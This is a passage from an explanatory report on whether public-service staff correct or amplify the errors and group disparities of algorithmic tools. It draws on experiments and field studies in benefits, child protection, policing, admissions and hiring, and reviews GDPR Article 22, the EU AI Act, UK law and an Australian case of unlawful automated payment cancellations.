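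Caseworkers were more likely to give a wrong answer after seeing a right suggestion than to give the right answer after seeing a wrong one. On the 35 questions where at least some people saw a wrong suggestion, caseworkers who saw a right suggestion still answered wrongly 27% of the time, while those who saw a wrong suggestion answered correctly only 18.5% of the time. If a chatbot were right on 80% of such questions and people reacted in the same way, they would score about 62%, far above the 38% they managed unaided but far below the chatbot.

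These caseworkers advise applicants rather than decide their claims, and they cover a dozen or more programmes, so government eligibility staff would probably know the rules better. Staff at work can also open the policy manual. On the other hand, staff using a real chatbot would have to ask it good questions, whereas this one supplied a suggestion automatically. About 37% of participants failed a demanding attention check, but Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results because caseworkers' attention is divided in real offices too.

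The experiment was based on a chatbot made by the company Nava, and the chatbot also ran in a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a summary of the evaluation, reports that use tended to decline. Nava explains that caseworkers who checked benefits only once or twice a month forgot the tool existed, while others preferred the official websites or thought they already knew the answer. Staff who forget the tool are neither misled nor helped by it, and an agency could easily mistake their lack of use for careful independent judgement.

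### Police officers who had already made up their minds

In the chatbot experiment, people often abandoned a correct answer. *'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) found that Dutch police officers were more inclined to trust a tool when it agreed with them. The researchers gave 124 officers up to three invented crimes, each with a map and two places to wait for the fleeing suspects, and a mock AI system recommended one of the places. Interviews beforehand had shown which place most officers would favour. After a raid on a cash machine, for instance, officers expect the robbers to head for the motorway.

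The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation matched this expectation and whether it came with an explanation. Officers rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. The average was about 5.3 when the recommendation matched their expectation. When it did not, the average was 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one, though this difference could be due to chance. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it.

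Selten and colleagues conclude that officers do not trust AI blindly. But officers trusted unexpected recommendations only modestly less than expected ones, and still rated them above the middle of the scale. The experiment had no right answer, so it cannot show whether officers corrected mistakes. An officer who rejects the tool's recommendation and goes to the motorway out of habit may be making a mistake.

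Experienced staff may let their own expectations affect which scores they question. A benefits official who expects a certain type of claimant to cheat may question a low fraud score for such a claimant but accept a high one. Explaining the score may not help much. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) reports that explanations combining text and pictures made retired police officers trust a crime prediction tool more but did not improve their decisions.

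### Admissions officers who hardly reacted to the score

Experts can also make decisions that barely depend on which score they see. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested this at a selective American university with 19,545 applications from the 2021–22 admissions cycle. The researchers built two models that predicted admission about equally well and differed only in which past years they had learned from. Each model scored applicants from 1 to 10. The two scores differed for 73% of applicants, and the researchers chose at random which one admissions officers saw. This let them change the advice on real cases without knowingly giving anyone a less accurate score.

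Where the scores differed, showing the higher one raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The data rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so a one-point effect would have raised their chances by about a quarter. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a large influence than against a moderate one.

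Lee and colleagues also say they cannot tell which of two explanations accounts for the result. Officers may have given the score little weight, in which case the tool adds little. Or they may have used it but sensibly treated a six and an eight as much the same, in which case it may still help them distinguish a two from a nine. Neither explanation amounts to correcting errors, since neither of the two scores was the true one.

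The university gave its officers essays and recommendation letters, and presented the score only as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention. An Estonian employment counsellor who has a risk estimate and meets the client in person is in a similar situation. But an official who must justify every departure from a funding level might follow the tool far more closely.

### Why staff trust a tool too much and too little

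Automation bias is the tendency to accept a tool's result even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a tool's advice even when following it would give better results. The Los Angeles caseworkers made both kinds of error in one sitting because they had no way to tell the chatbot's good suggestions from its bad ones. Their estimates of its accuracy had almost no relationship to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04).

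The Allegheny staff probably did better mainly because they could check the tool's results against the call and the records, while the caseworkers had only their memory of the rules. People with nothing to check a result against can only decide how much to trust the tool in general, so they tend to follow its right and wrong answers at similar rates. Expertise can partly make up for the lack of separate information. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on decisions in teaching, tutors who saw a wrong AI label made the wrong choice 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for people recruited online.

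The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Most agencies unintentionally build this extra work into their systems. An official can accept level three with one click, but has to write a paragraph to change it.

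Timing affects which error people make. An official who sees the score first may look for facts that fit it, while one who has already formed a view, as the police officers had, may dismiss a score that contradicts it. Confidence also affects which error they make. Caseworkers who knew a rule but were unsure of it deferred to the chatbot, while others were sure enough of a wrong answer to reject a correct suggestion.

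People could adjust their trust in a tool if they found out how cases ended, but welfare staff are more likely to learn about some errors than others. An official who investigates a flagged claim and finds nothing can see that the tool was wrong, but may never hear about a fraudulent claim it missed or a person whose needs it understated. Staff can therefore grow sceptical of the tool's flags while trusting it too much when it doesn't flag a case.

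Long experience with a tool can lead staff to rely on it less or more. Lee and colleagues cite a study of felony sentencing in Virginia by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, in which judges used risk scores less over time. But Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) warn in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, a guide for the public sector, that inattention seems to get worse as automation gets better. If so, a more accurate tool makes oversight harder both by raising the ratio that overrides have to reach and by giving staff fewer reminders to look for errors.

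Researchers disagree about whether experts are less prone to these problems than novices. Zerilli and colleagues say experts are just as prone. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four involved experts doing tasks from their own work, whereas many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. Thirteen studies are too few to settle the question. Experts may do well when they judge each case themselves and poorly when they mainly watch a machine that rarely fails. If so, the design of the job would matter more than the person's training.

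It is unclear whether people more often reject a tool's correct advice or accept its incorrect advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants from the US Military Academy and the general public both rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. This result depends partly on how often the advice was correct, because more correct advice gives people more chances to wrongly reject it. Incorrect advice also does not always make people less accurate. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who received a model's top two answers improved from 43.5% to 60.9% correct on questions the model got right. On questions it got wrong, they scored 24.6% with its help and 19.3% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

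The most worrying pattern appears in an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova (2024), cited by Lee and colleagues, in which human monitors were less likely to step in on the least accurate recommendations. Under the override arithmetic, monitors who behaved this way would lower a tool's accuracy however good it was.

### A study that would settle it for one agency

An agency cannot tell from the results for police officers, admissions officers or Allegheny County whether its own staff correct its tool's mistakes. It could find out with a simple test of its own staff and tool. For example, suppose that officials in a home care scheme like the one that assessed the fictional Mrs Walsh may change the tool's funding level.

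The agency would calculate the tool's result for every applicant but randomly decide which officials see it. One group would work without the tool, another would use it as normal, and a third would record a level before seeing the tool's result and making a final decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) stresses that researchers need a baseline of human decisions that the AI has not influenced, and most agencies lose it when they start using a tool. The third group would also show how often officials who started with the wrong level switched to the tool's correct one, and how often those who started with the right level kept it when the tool was wrong.

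Establishing the right level is the hard part. Two experienced assessors could separately visit each applicant in the sample, without knowing the tool's result or the official's decision, and then agree on a level. Their visits would cost money, but past awards and appeal results could not replace them. To protect the applicants, the agency could pay the assessors' level whenever it was higher than the official's.

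If about 80% of decisions are right, the agency would need roughly 1,500 applicants in each group to reliably detect a difference of four percentage points. It would need more if officials differ a lot from one another, since the cases that one person decides are not independent. The trial should also run for at least several months, because staff may use a new tool more in the first weeks than later.

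If officials using the tool did best, the agency would have good reason to keep that arrangement. If the tool alone did better, managers could check which kinds of override made the results worse before deciding whether to restrict them. If officials did better without the tool, the agency should stop using it. These results would apply only to that version of the tool and to similar staff and workloads.

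The agency should also report how often the two visiting assessors disagreed before they settled on a level. If they were two levels apart in a third of cases, a difference of four percentage points between the groups would mean very little.

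## Whether staff narrow or widen gaps between groups

Staff who correct more mistakes than they make can still widen the gap between two groups, because the gap depends on which group's results they change. Suppose a tool flags 30% of Group A and 50% of Group B for investigation, and staff can clear a flag after reading the file.

| Flags that staff clear | Group A still flagged | Group B still flagged | Gap | Group B's rate compared with Group A's |
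|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 50% | 20 points | 1.7 times |
| A fifth of A's, two fifths of B's | 24% | 30% | 6 points | 1.25 times |
| Two fifths of A's, a fifth of B's | 18% | 40% | 22 points | 2.2 times |
| A fifth in both groups | 24% | 40% | 16 points | 1.7 times |

With 1,000 people in each group, staff clear 260 flags when they shrink the gap to 6 points, and 220 when they widen it to 22. If an agency published only its number of overrides, the public could not tell whether staff had narrowed or widened the gap. Clearing the same number of flags could even have opposite effects. For example, clearing 100 would cut the gap to 10 points if they all belonged to Group B, but raise it to 30 if they all belonged to Group A.

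If staff clear the same share of flags in both groups, the gap in flag rates falls by 4 points because fewer people are flagged, but Group B's rate is still 1.7 times Group A's. The staff haven't corrected any bias in the tool, so it is worth looking at the ratio as well as the difference.

As with accuracy, researchers can compare staff who use a tool with the tool alone or with staff who work without it, and the two comparisons can give different results.

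### Staff compared with the tool alone

The best-known evidence that staff narrow gaps between groups comes from Allegheny County's child protection hotline, where staff also worked around faulty scores. A hotline worker gathers information about a report, recommends whether to investigate, and then runs the tool. A supervisor sees both the recommendation and the score, and decides. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared these decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more out of 20.

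They first reported that the tool alone would have produced a 20-point gap between Black and White children, which staff reduced to 9 points. The county then told them that it used a different dataset and different rules for excluding cases, and supplied new files. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations with these results:

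| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points | 1.18 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points | 1.36 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points | 1.16 |

Following the tool alone would have meant investigating more children of both races, so some of the difference in points comes from staff investigating fewer families. But the ratio fell too, which means staff went against the tool's high scores relatively more often for Black children.

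The table also shows that the gap was almost the same after staff got the tool as before. So in these figures, staff stopped the tool from widening the gap, but the tool did little to narrow the gap staff already produced.

Cheng and colleagues also observed and interviewed staff. They concluded that staff reduced the disparity by considering everything they knew about a family and allowing for the tool's limitations. The tool drew on records such as criminal history and use of public benefits, which can stay on file for years. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the study, describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. The worker said a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". Staff who ignore old records could narrow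 a racial gap without considering race.

The result depends heavily on the hypothetical policy. If the county had automated only its "mandatory" label, which it gives to the very highest scores, it would have investigated 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of White children, a gap of 11.7 percentage points. By that comparison, staff would seem to have reduced the gap by less than half as much. With the new data, the tool alone also went from looking 4.5 points more accurate than staff using it to looking 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their analysis can show which is better.

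Recent evidence from recruiting suggests the same. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) examines 58,765 vacancies that recruiters handled at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 candidates from a database of CVs. Recruiters could look through the list or skip it, and could then search the database themselves.

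Kaya and Bogers divided women's chance of being contacted about a job by men's, so that 1 means equal chances. The ratio was 0.81 when recruiters skipped the software's list and searched by hand. It would have been 0.70 if they had contacted the software's top candidates. When recruiters looked at the list and then searched, it was 0.85, higher than with either method alone. Most of the improvement came from searching. The ratio was 0.79 for candidates recruiters picked from the list and 0.88 for those they found afterwards.

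It isn't clear that seeing the list caused this. Recruiters chose which vacancies to use it for, so they may have used it more for jobs that suited more of the women in the database. They also couldn't see candidates' names, photos or gender, so they could hardly have balanced the numbers on purpose unless they guessed gender from work histories. And the ratio compares everyone with a CV online, qualified or not, so a ratio below 1 for an electrician's job may partly reflect who trains as an electrician.

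### Staff compared with themselves

In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) criticise the comparison with Allegheny's tool alone as purely theoretical, because the tool was not designed to work without people. They instead compared what staff did before and after the county introduced the tool, using reports from 2010 to 2020.

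Before staff had the tool, they were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a White child. The researchers later calculated risk scores for these reports, and among reports with the same score, the difference was 6 points. The overall gap narrowed by 3.3 points once staff had the tool. The gap in how often the county removed children from home within three months narrowed by about 1.7 points, or roughly half.

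To check whether this second change was just part of a wider trend, they used a comparison group of reports that Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate whatever the score, so the tool could not have affected those decisions. Relative to that group, removals for the other reports still became more equal.

Most of the narrowing came from families with high scores, for whom the county's system recommends an investigation by default. This makes it harder to credit staff with correcting a biased tool, because the gap shrank most where the county put the most pressure on them to follow it. One possible reason is that staff had previously let some high-risk White families go without a visit. The gap also became more consistent between workers, as supporters of standard procedures would expect.

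Two of the three authors helped develop the tool, and a before-and-after study can't entirely rule out other changes in the county. The narrowing is larger than the 0.7 points in Stapleton and colleagues' figures, probably because the studies cover different years and count cases differently. Still, in both studies, staff with the tool didn't produce a larger racial gap than staff without it.

Staff turnover could change how staff affect gaps between groups. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers made decisions closer to the tool's scores than colleagues who had done the job before the tool was introduced. It found no evidence that the effect of experience differed by the child's race. But if the tool alone would produce a larger gap than staff using it do, an agency that gradually loses its experienced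 staff should keep checking whether the gap is growing.

#### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial, which gives much firmer evidence of a tool's effects. It covered 4,681 children reported to child protection services in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. They could see a score from 1 to 20 estimating the child's risk of entering foster care within two years, but only for about half of the households, chosen at random.

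The score summarised the family's past contact with social services and left out the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. Teams didn't have to use the score, but they recorded it in their notes in 73% of the cases where they could see one.

The researchers measured harm using statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after the report. They combined six kinds of visit that can indicate abuse or neglect, including injuries and exposure to drugs. Harm was 0.05 standard deviations lower when teams could see the score, a small but statistically significant improvement. Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, although that result alone narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance.

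Teams achieved this while investigating about 30% of families, as they did without the tool. They seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores, and did not shift towards those with the highest scores. With the tool, children in families they did not investigate later came to less harm, and investigators found injuries more often on the children they visited. Notes from the meetings mention custody, siblings and recent changes more often when teams could see the score. Grimon and Mills think the tool saved staff the work of piecing together a family's history, which left them more attention for the new allegation.

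The score may have narrowed the racial gap in investigations. Without it, teams were about 20 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child. With it, the gap was about 13 points smaller, but this estimate is so imprecise that there may have been no change. The difference was clearest among children with below-average scores, where a gap of about 43 points almost disappeared. Among children with above-average scores, the gap stayed at about 11 points.

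However, only 170 of the children were Black, and some subgroups contained as few as 23 of them. Grimon and Mills's preregistered analysis used the full range of scores instead of splitting them at the middle. Its result was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

The study also tested whether the tool reduced differences in harm between groups. Without it, Hispanic children, girls and children from low-income families had worse hospital outcomes than other children, and Black children probably did too. With it, the estimated differences were 55% to 82% smaller, but each of these reductions could be due to chance. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four groups together, but a software error had caused it.

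The law did not allow the county to let the tool decide alone, so Grimon and Mills could only estimate what would have happened if it had. They assumed that the county would have investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. It would then have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than unaided staff did. Children's health was slightly better when staff used the tool than estimated for the tool alone, even under assumptions that favoured the tool, but the difference could be due to chance.

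The trial is good evidence that a tool can help staff protect children, but weaker evidence that it makes their decisions more equal. It is also part of a research programme that one of the tool's developers helps to lead, so a repeat by an unconnected team in a place with more Black families would be valuable.

### When staff bring their own preferences

In child protection, staff had information that the tool lacked. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when staff have no such information. Their experiment involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. It covered hiring and lending, so it is only indirect evidence about public services, but it tested human oversight of a biased tool more directly than any of the field studies.

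The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to pay back. They used the results to train two kinds of model to predict who would do well. The "generic" model used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" model left both out, which lowered measured accuracy from about 91% to 85%.

Each professional then made twelve choices, each between two applicants. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone, with the fair model, or with the generic one. They paid each professional based on how well one of the applicants they chose performed. Those with a model saw its grade for each applicant and the reasons for that grade. The researchers also told them whether the model might lead them to discriminate.

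The warning made little difference. Professionals followed the generic model about as much as the fair one, and neither very closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the model.

| Who decided | Effect on gender | Effect on nationality |
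|---|---|---|
| Professionals alone | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| With the fair model | No clear preference | Favoured Germans |
| With the generic model | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The fair model removed a bias against men, which readers might not expect if they hear only that it "reduced gender bias". It didn't remove the bias against Italians. The generic model influenced each choice only weakly, but this was enough to switch the overall preference from women to men, and oversight by experienced professionals did not prevent it.

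Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair model to suit their preferences, and followed the generic model more when its output agreed with them. Their data support the first claim better than the second. People's stated preferences affected their choices about as much with either model as with no model.

In interviews afterwards, 13 of the professionals said they saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary by the EU Policy Lab, the European Commission body behind the research, recommends several measures, including showing decision-makers data on their own results and possible biases. That seems sensible, because a single choice between two people cannot reveal a preference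 for Germans.

#### Selective adherence

Officials may follow a tool's advice when it matches what they already believe about a group and question it when it doesn't, a pattern called selective adherence. This could lead to discrimination even when the tool's error rates are equal across groups, because officials would correct its mistakes about one group and accept its mistakes about another.

The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants made a hypothetical personnel decision about teachers, using a prediction of how well each teacher would perform. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

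The first experiment, with 605 participants, tested only for automation bias. Participants saw other evidence that conflicted with the prediction, and they were no more likely to follow an algorithm than an expert. The second, with 904 participants, repeated that result and added the teachers' ethnic background. People were more likely to follow a negative prediction when it fitted a stereotype about a minority. But they did this about as much with the expert's advice as with the algorithm's, so the experiment provides no evidence that algorithms make the problem worse than human advice does.

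The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants. It again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, then recent news, had made Dutch civil servants more alert to discrimination and to biased algorithms. That is plausible, but they had no similar group of civil servants from before the scandal. Civil servants may always have behaved differently from the public, or these participants may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

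Selective adherence is therefore possible, but the evidence for it is mixed. Officials who avoid it in an experiment about discrimination might not avoid it when they are busy at work years later.

#### Older evidence from American courts

Much of the concern about selective adherence comes from research on tools that estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to make such estimates, some with a tool's prediction and some without. People with the prediction still did worse than the tool alone. They also responded unevenly to the prediction, which tended to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for White ones. In a second paper that year, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tested several ways of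 presenting predictions for both bail and lending, and found bias in how people used the predictions every time.

The economist Alex Albright studied bail decisions by judges in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019). Unlike the online workers' answers, these decisions affected real defendants' freedom. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. For low or moderate scores, the recommended default was release without a money payment, but judges could override this if they gave a reason.

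Racial disparities in bail grew after the law. Albright found that judges were more likely to override the lenient default for Black defendants with a moderate score than for similar White defendants. Judges in counties with a larger White population also took up the new default more than judges in counties with a larger Black population. That difference alone would widen the statewide gap, even if every judge treated the people in their own court alike. Cheng and colleagues, who found the opposite in Allegheny, point out that the judges' decisions with the tool were more unequal than both their earlier decisions and the tool's recommendations.

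These studies are from 2019, and the tools in them were simple scores. But many agencies still use simple scores, and how people respond to them may not have changed much.

### Why the results differ

Whether staff narrow or widen a gap depends largely on whether they and the tool favour the same group. In the hiring and lending experiment, the professionals favoured women and the generic model favoured men, so each could offset the other. On nationality, the professionals were less able to offset the model because they also favoured Germans overall, although the Italians among them tended to prefer Italians. An agency therefore can't predict the effect of oversight by auditing the tool alone. It also has to know which groups its staff favour, which it can find out only by recording decisions they make without the tool.

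The information available to staff probably explains more. The hotline workers in Allegheny and the teams in Colorado had the allegation itself, which gave them a legitimate reason to treat two families with the same score differently. The professionals in Italy and Germany saw the same six facts about each applicant as the generic model. They could disagree with it only by weighing those facts differently, which left plenty of room for a preference about gender or nationality. An official who gets a risk score and little other information about a case is in much the same position.

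An override can also help or harm the person it concerns. Kentucky judges who overrode the recommended default usually treated the defendant more harshly, whereas Allegheny supervisors who overrode a high score spared the family an investigation. Prejudice against Black people would therefore lead to more overrides for Black defendants in Kentucky, but fewer for high-scoring Black families in Allegheny. Equal override rates could hide this discrimination unless monitoring reports separate overrides that help people from those that harm them.

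Local norms also seem to matter. Kentucky's counties used the same tool differently under the same law. In Colorado, managers encouraged staff to use the score without relying on it, and staff told the researchers that they wanted to treat families more equally. Staff also had to discuss decisions as a team and agree unanimously, so no one could act on a stereotype without the others' agreement. Some improvements for disadvantaged groups appeared larger in bigger teams, although the county didn't assign team sizes at random.

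These studies can't show which explanation matters most, because their settings differ in all of these ways at once. An agency could test the explanations one at a time, for instance by giving all its officials the same score but letting a random half also read what the applicant said in the interview. A smaller gap between groups in that half would probably be due to the extra information. A larger gap would show that officials were using interviews to confirm what they already thought.

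### When a smaller gap means better decisions

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a gap in investigations can be justified if children in one group really face more danger. Staff who narrow such a gap may leave some of those children without help.

Suppose a tool flags 50 people out of 100 in Group B, and 20 of the flags are wrong. If staff clear those 20, the gap between the groups shrinks and the decisions improve. If they clear 20 of the correct flags instead, the gap shrinks by the same amount, but 20 people who should have been investigated are not, and the 20 whom the tool wrongly flagged are still investigated. Statistics on flags and overrides would be the same in both cases.

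To tell these apart, researchers need to know what happened to people afterwards, including those the agency left alone. Child protection agencies often use removal from home as the outcome, as Rittenhouse and colleagues did when they found fewer false positives and false negatives among both Black and White children. But the same system decides whether to remove a child, usually after an investigation. If staff wrongly ignore a report, the figures may therefore never show the mistake. Stapleton and colleagues make a similar point about measuring the accuracy of the Allegheny tool.

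Hospital records are better because people outside the agency create them and they also cover children whom nobody investigated. They can still mislead if one group goes to hospital less often with the same injury, just as medical costs understated how ill Black patients were. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills found no detectable rise in harm among low-scoring Black children after teams began investigating fewer of them, but there were too few of these children to rule out a serious increase.

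Settling whether staff narrow or widen gaps between groups would require a larger trial like Colorado's. Researchers would report, for each group, how many people did not get action they needed and how many faced action they did not need.

Measuring a change in a gap requires a large sample because it involves four averages, one for each group with and without the tool. If the agency investigates about 40% of people, it would need roughly 3,000 people in each of the four categories, or 12,000 altogether, to reliably detect a change of five percentage points. It would need more if many of them were siblings, because staff decide siblings' cases together.

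Other services would need to measure different outcomes. A benefits agency could fully check a random sample of claims, and a home care scheme could send independent assessors to a random sample of applicants, including those it had refused. Staff would have made the service fairer if the gap in care narrowed and fewer people in the disadvantaged group went without help they needed. That group would have gained nothing if the gap narrowed because staff had cut care for everyone else.

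## Whether human control can be more than a formality

The child protection teams in Colorado heard each allegation read aloud, discussed it and were free to ignore the score. Many officials who sign off on a tool's results have none of those advantages, yet their agency can still say that a person made the decision. European and British laws are meant to distinguish real involvement from a mere signature, but they include little about the working conditions that make real involvement possible.

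### What European data protection law asks

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as refusing a benefit clearly does. The article has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Public bodies mostly rely on the last exception, so a parliament that wants automated benefit decisions can pass a law allowing them.

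Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidance from 2018, the EU's data protection regulators warned that a "token gesture" by an employee would not take a decision outside Article 22. The employee needs the authority and competence to change the result, and should consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have had to answer for the score. SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain its calculation, and the lender could say that an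 employee had made the decision but could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

By analogy, an agency's legal position is weak if its officials nearly always follow a score, even if one of them signs each decision. But the court did not say how heavy the reliance has to be, and the case concerned a private contract. The Austrian court that approved the jobseeker model in 2025 emphasised that advisers had full authority to decide. Courts can reach different conclusions about the same tool depending on whether they consider what staff are allowed to do or what they usually do.

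Article 22 may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states' governments seemed to share some of that concern, since an early draft from the Council, which represents them, appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A draft by two European Parliament committees also largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

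The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations could not start until Parliament had agreed its own position. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies.

### What the AI Act will add, and when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets extra duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them.

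| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Mainly the developer | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, reverse or stop its output |
| 26 | The agency using it | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need; monitor the system; keep its logs; tell the people it helps to assess |
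| 27 | Public bodies, among others | Before first use, assess the risks to people's rights, say which groups it may affect, and describe the human oversight and complaints procedure |

None of these duties binds a benefits agency yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also part of the omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

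The Act will apply to tools already in service by then only if their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This grace period covers every copy of a product whose first copy was lawfully in use before the earlier deadline. An agency could therefore buy an unchanged 2027 product in 2028 and still have until 2030 to comply.

The same regulation softened the duty to ensure that agency staff have enough "AI literacy". Agencies must now take measures to support it, but need not guarantee any particular level. The regulation also lets agencies use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and they meet strict conditions. However, it does not require them to look for bias, and the permission helps little if applicants did not provide the data.

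Even when all of this applies, it will leave gaps. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness*, argue that the Act supports fairness only partly, because it has no rules on how an organisation should arrange oversight or how long it should last. An overseer with the right training can still have too many cases. The Act also does not cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so a European system like Robodebt would probably fall outside it, though not outside Article 22.

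### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten this part through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

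The definition is stricter than the old wording, but fewer restrictions now depend on it. British organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically, provided they tell the person and let them comment, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. The tighter restrictions still apply to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health data, so they still matter for disability benefits and social care. An ordinary income check, however, may need a human only if the claimant asks for one.

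This moves much of the protection from before the decision to after it, and so places more weight on claimants' ability to complain.

### A human decision that answered the wrong question

Australia has the clearest recent example of a computer system that leaves no room for the judgement the law requires. Jobseekers there have to complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments, and a largely automated system called the Targeted Compliance Framework tracks whether they do. Those who repeatedly miss tasks without a valid reason can enter a "penalty zone", where a first failure costs them one week's payment and a second costs two. After a third, they lose the payment and have to wait four weeks and apply again.

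Until April 2022, the law stated that a payment "must" be reduced or cancelled if an official found no reasonable excuse for such a failure. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate, for example, when somebody missed a morning appointment without a good excuse but turned up later the same day.

Staff had no chance to consider it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that officials still judged only the excuse. If they recorded a failure without one, the computer immediately cancelled the payment. This happened to 964 people before the employment department paused the cancellations in July 2024. The system then cancelled another 45 people's payments under a section of the law that the pause did not cover.

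An official had handled these cases, so anyone checking for a human in the loop would have found one. But that official was deciding the question in the old law, while the software decided the one in the new law.

The department told the Ombudsman that it had expected the amendment to reflect existing practice, so it planned no changes. Its policy staff assumed that the lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording implied. Quality checks also missed the error. Parliament had also ordered the head of the department to establish a Digital Protections Framework, covering matters including natural justice and freedom from bias, but the department still didn't have one more than three years later.

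Cancellation could have severe consequences because the ordinary payment, at most A$836.50 a fortnight, was already below an estimated poverty line of A$978 for a single adult. The Ombudsman concluded that the cancellations were contrary to law, but did not compare groups, so the report is not a finding of discrimination. If officials had been free to choose, some people would still have lost their payments, but an official would first have had to consider whether they should.

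More training or more time would not have fixed this. The officials needed a way to record "no excuse, but do not cancel".

### What staff need in order to disagree

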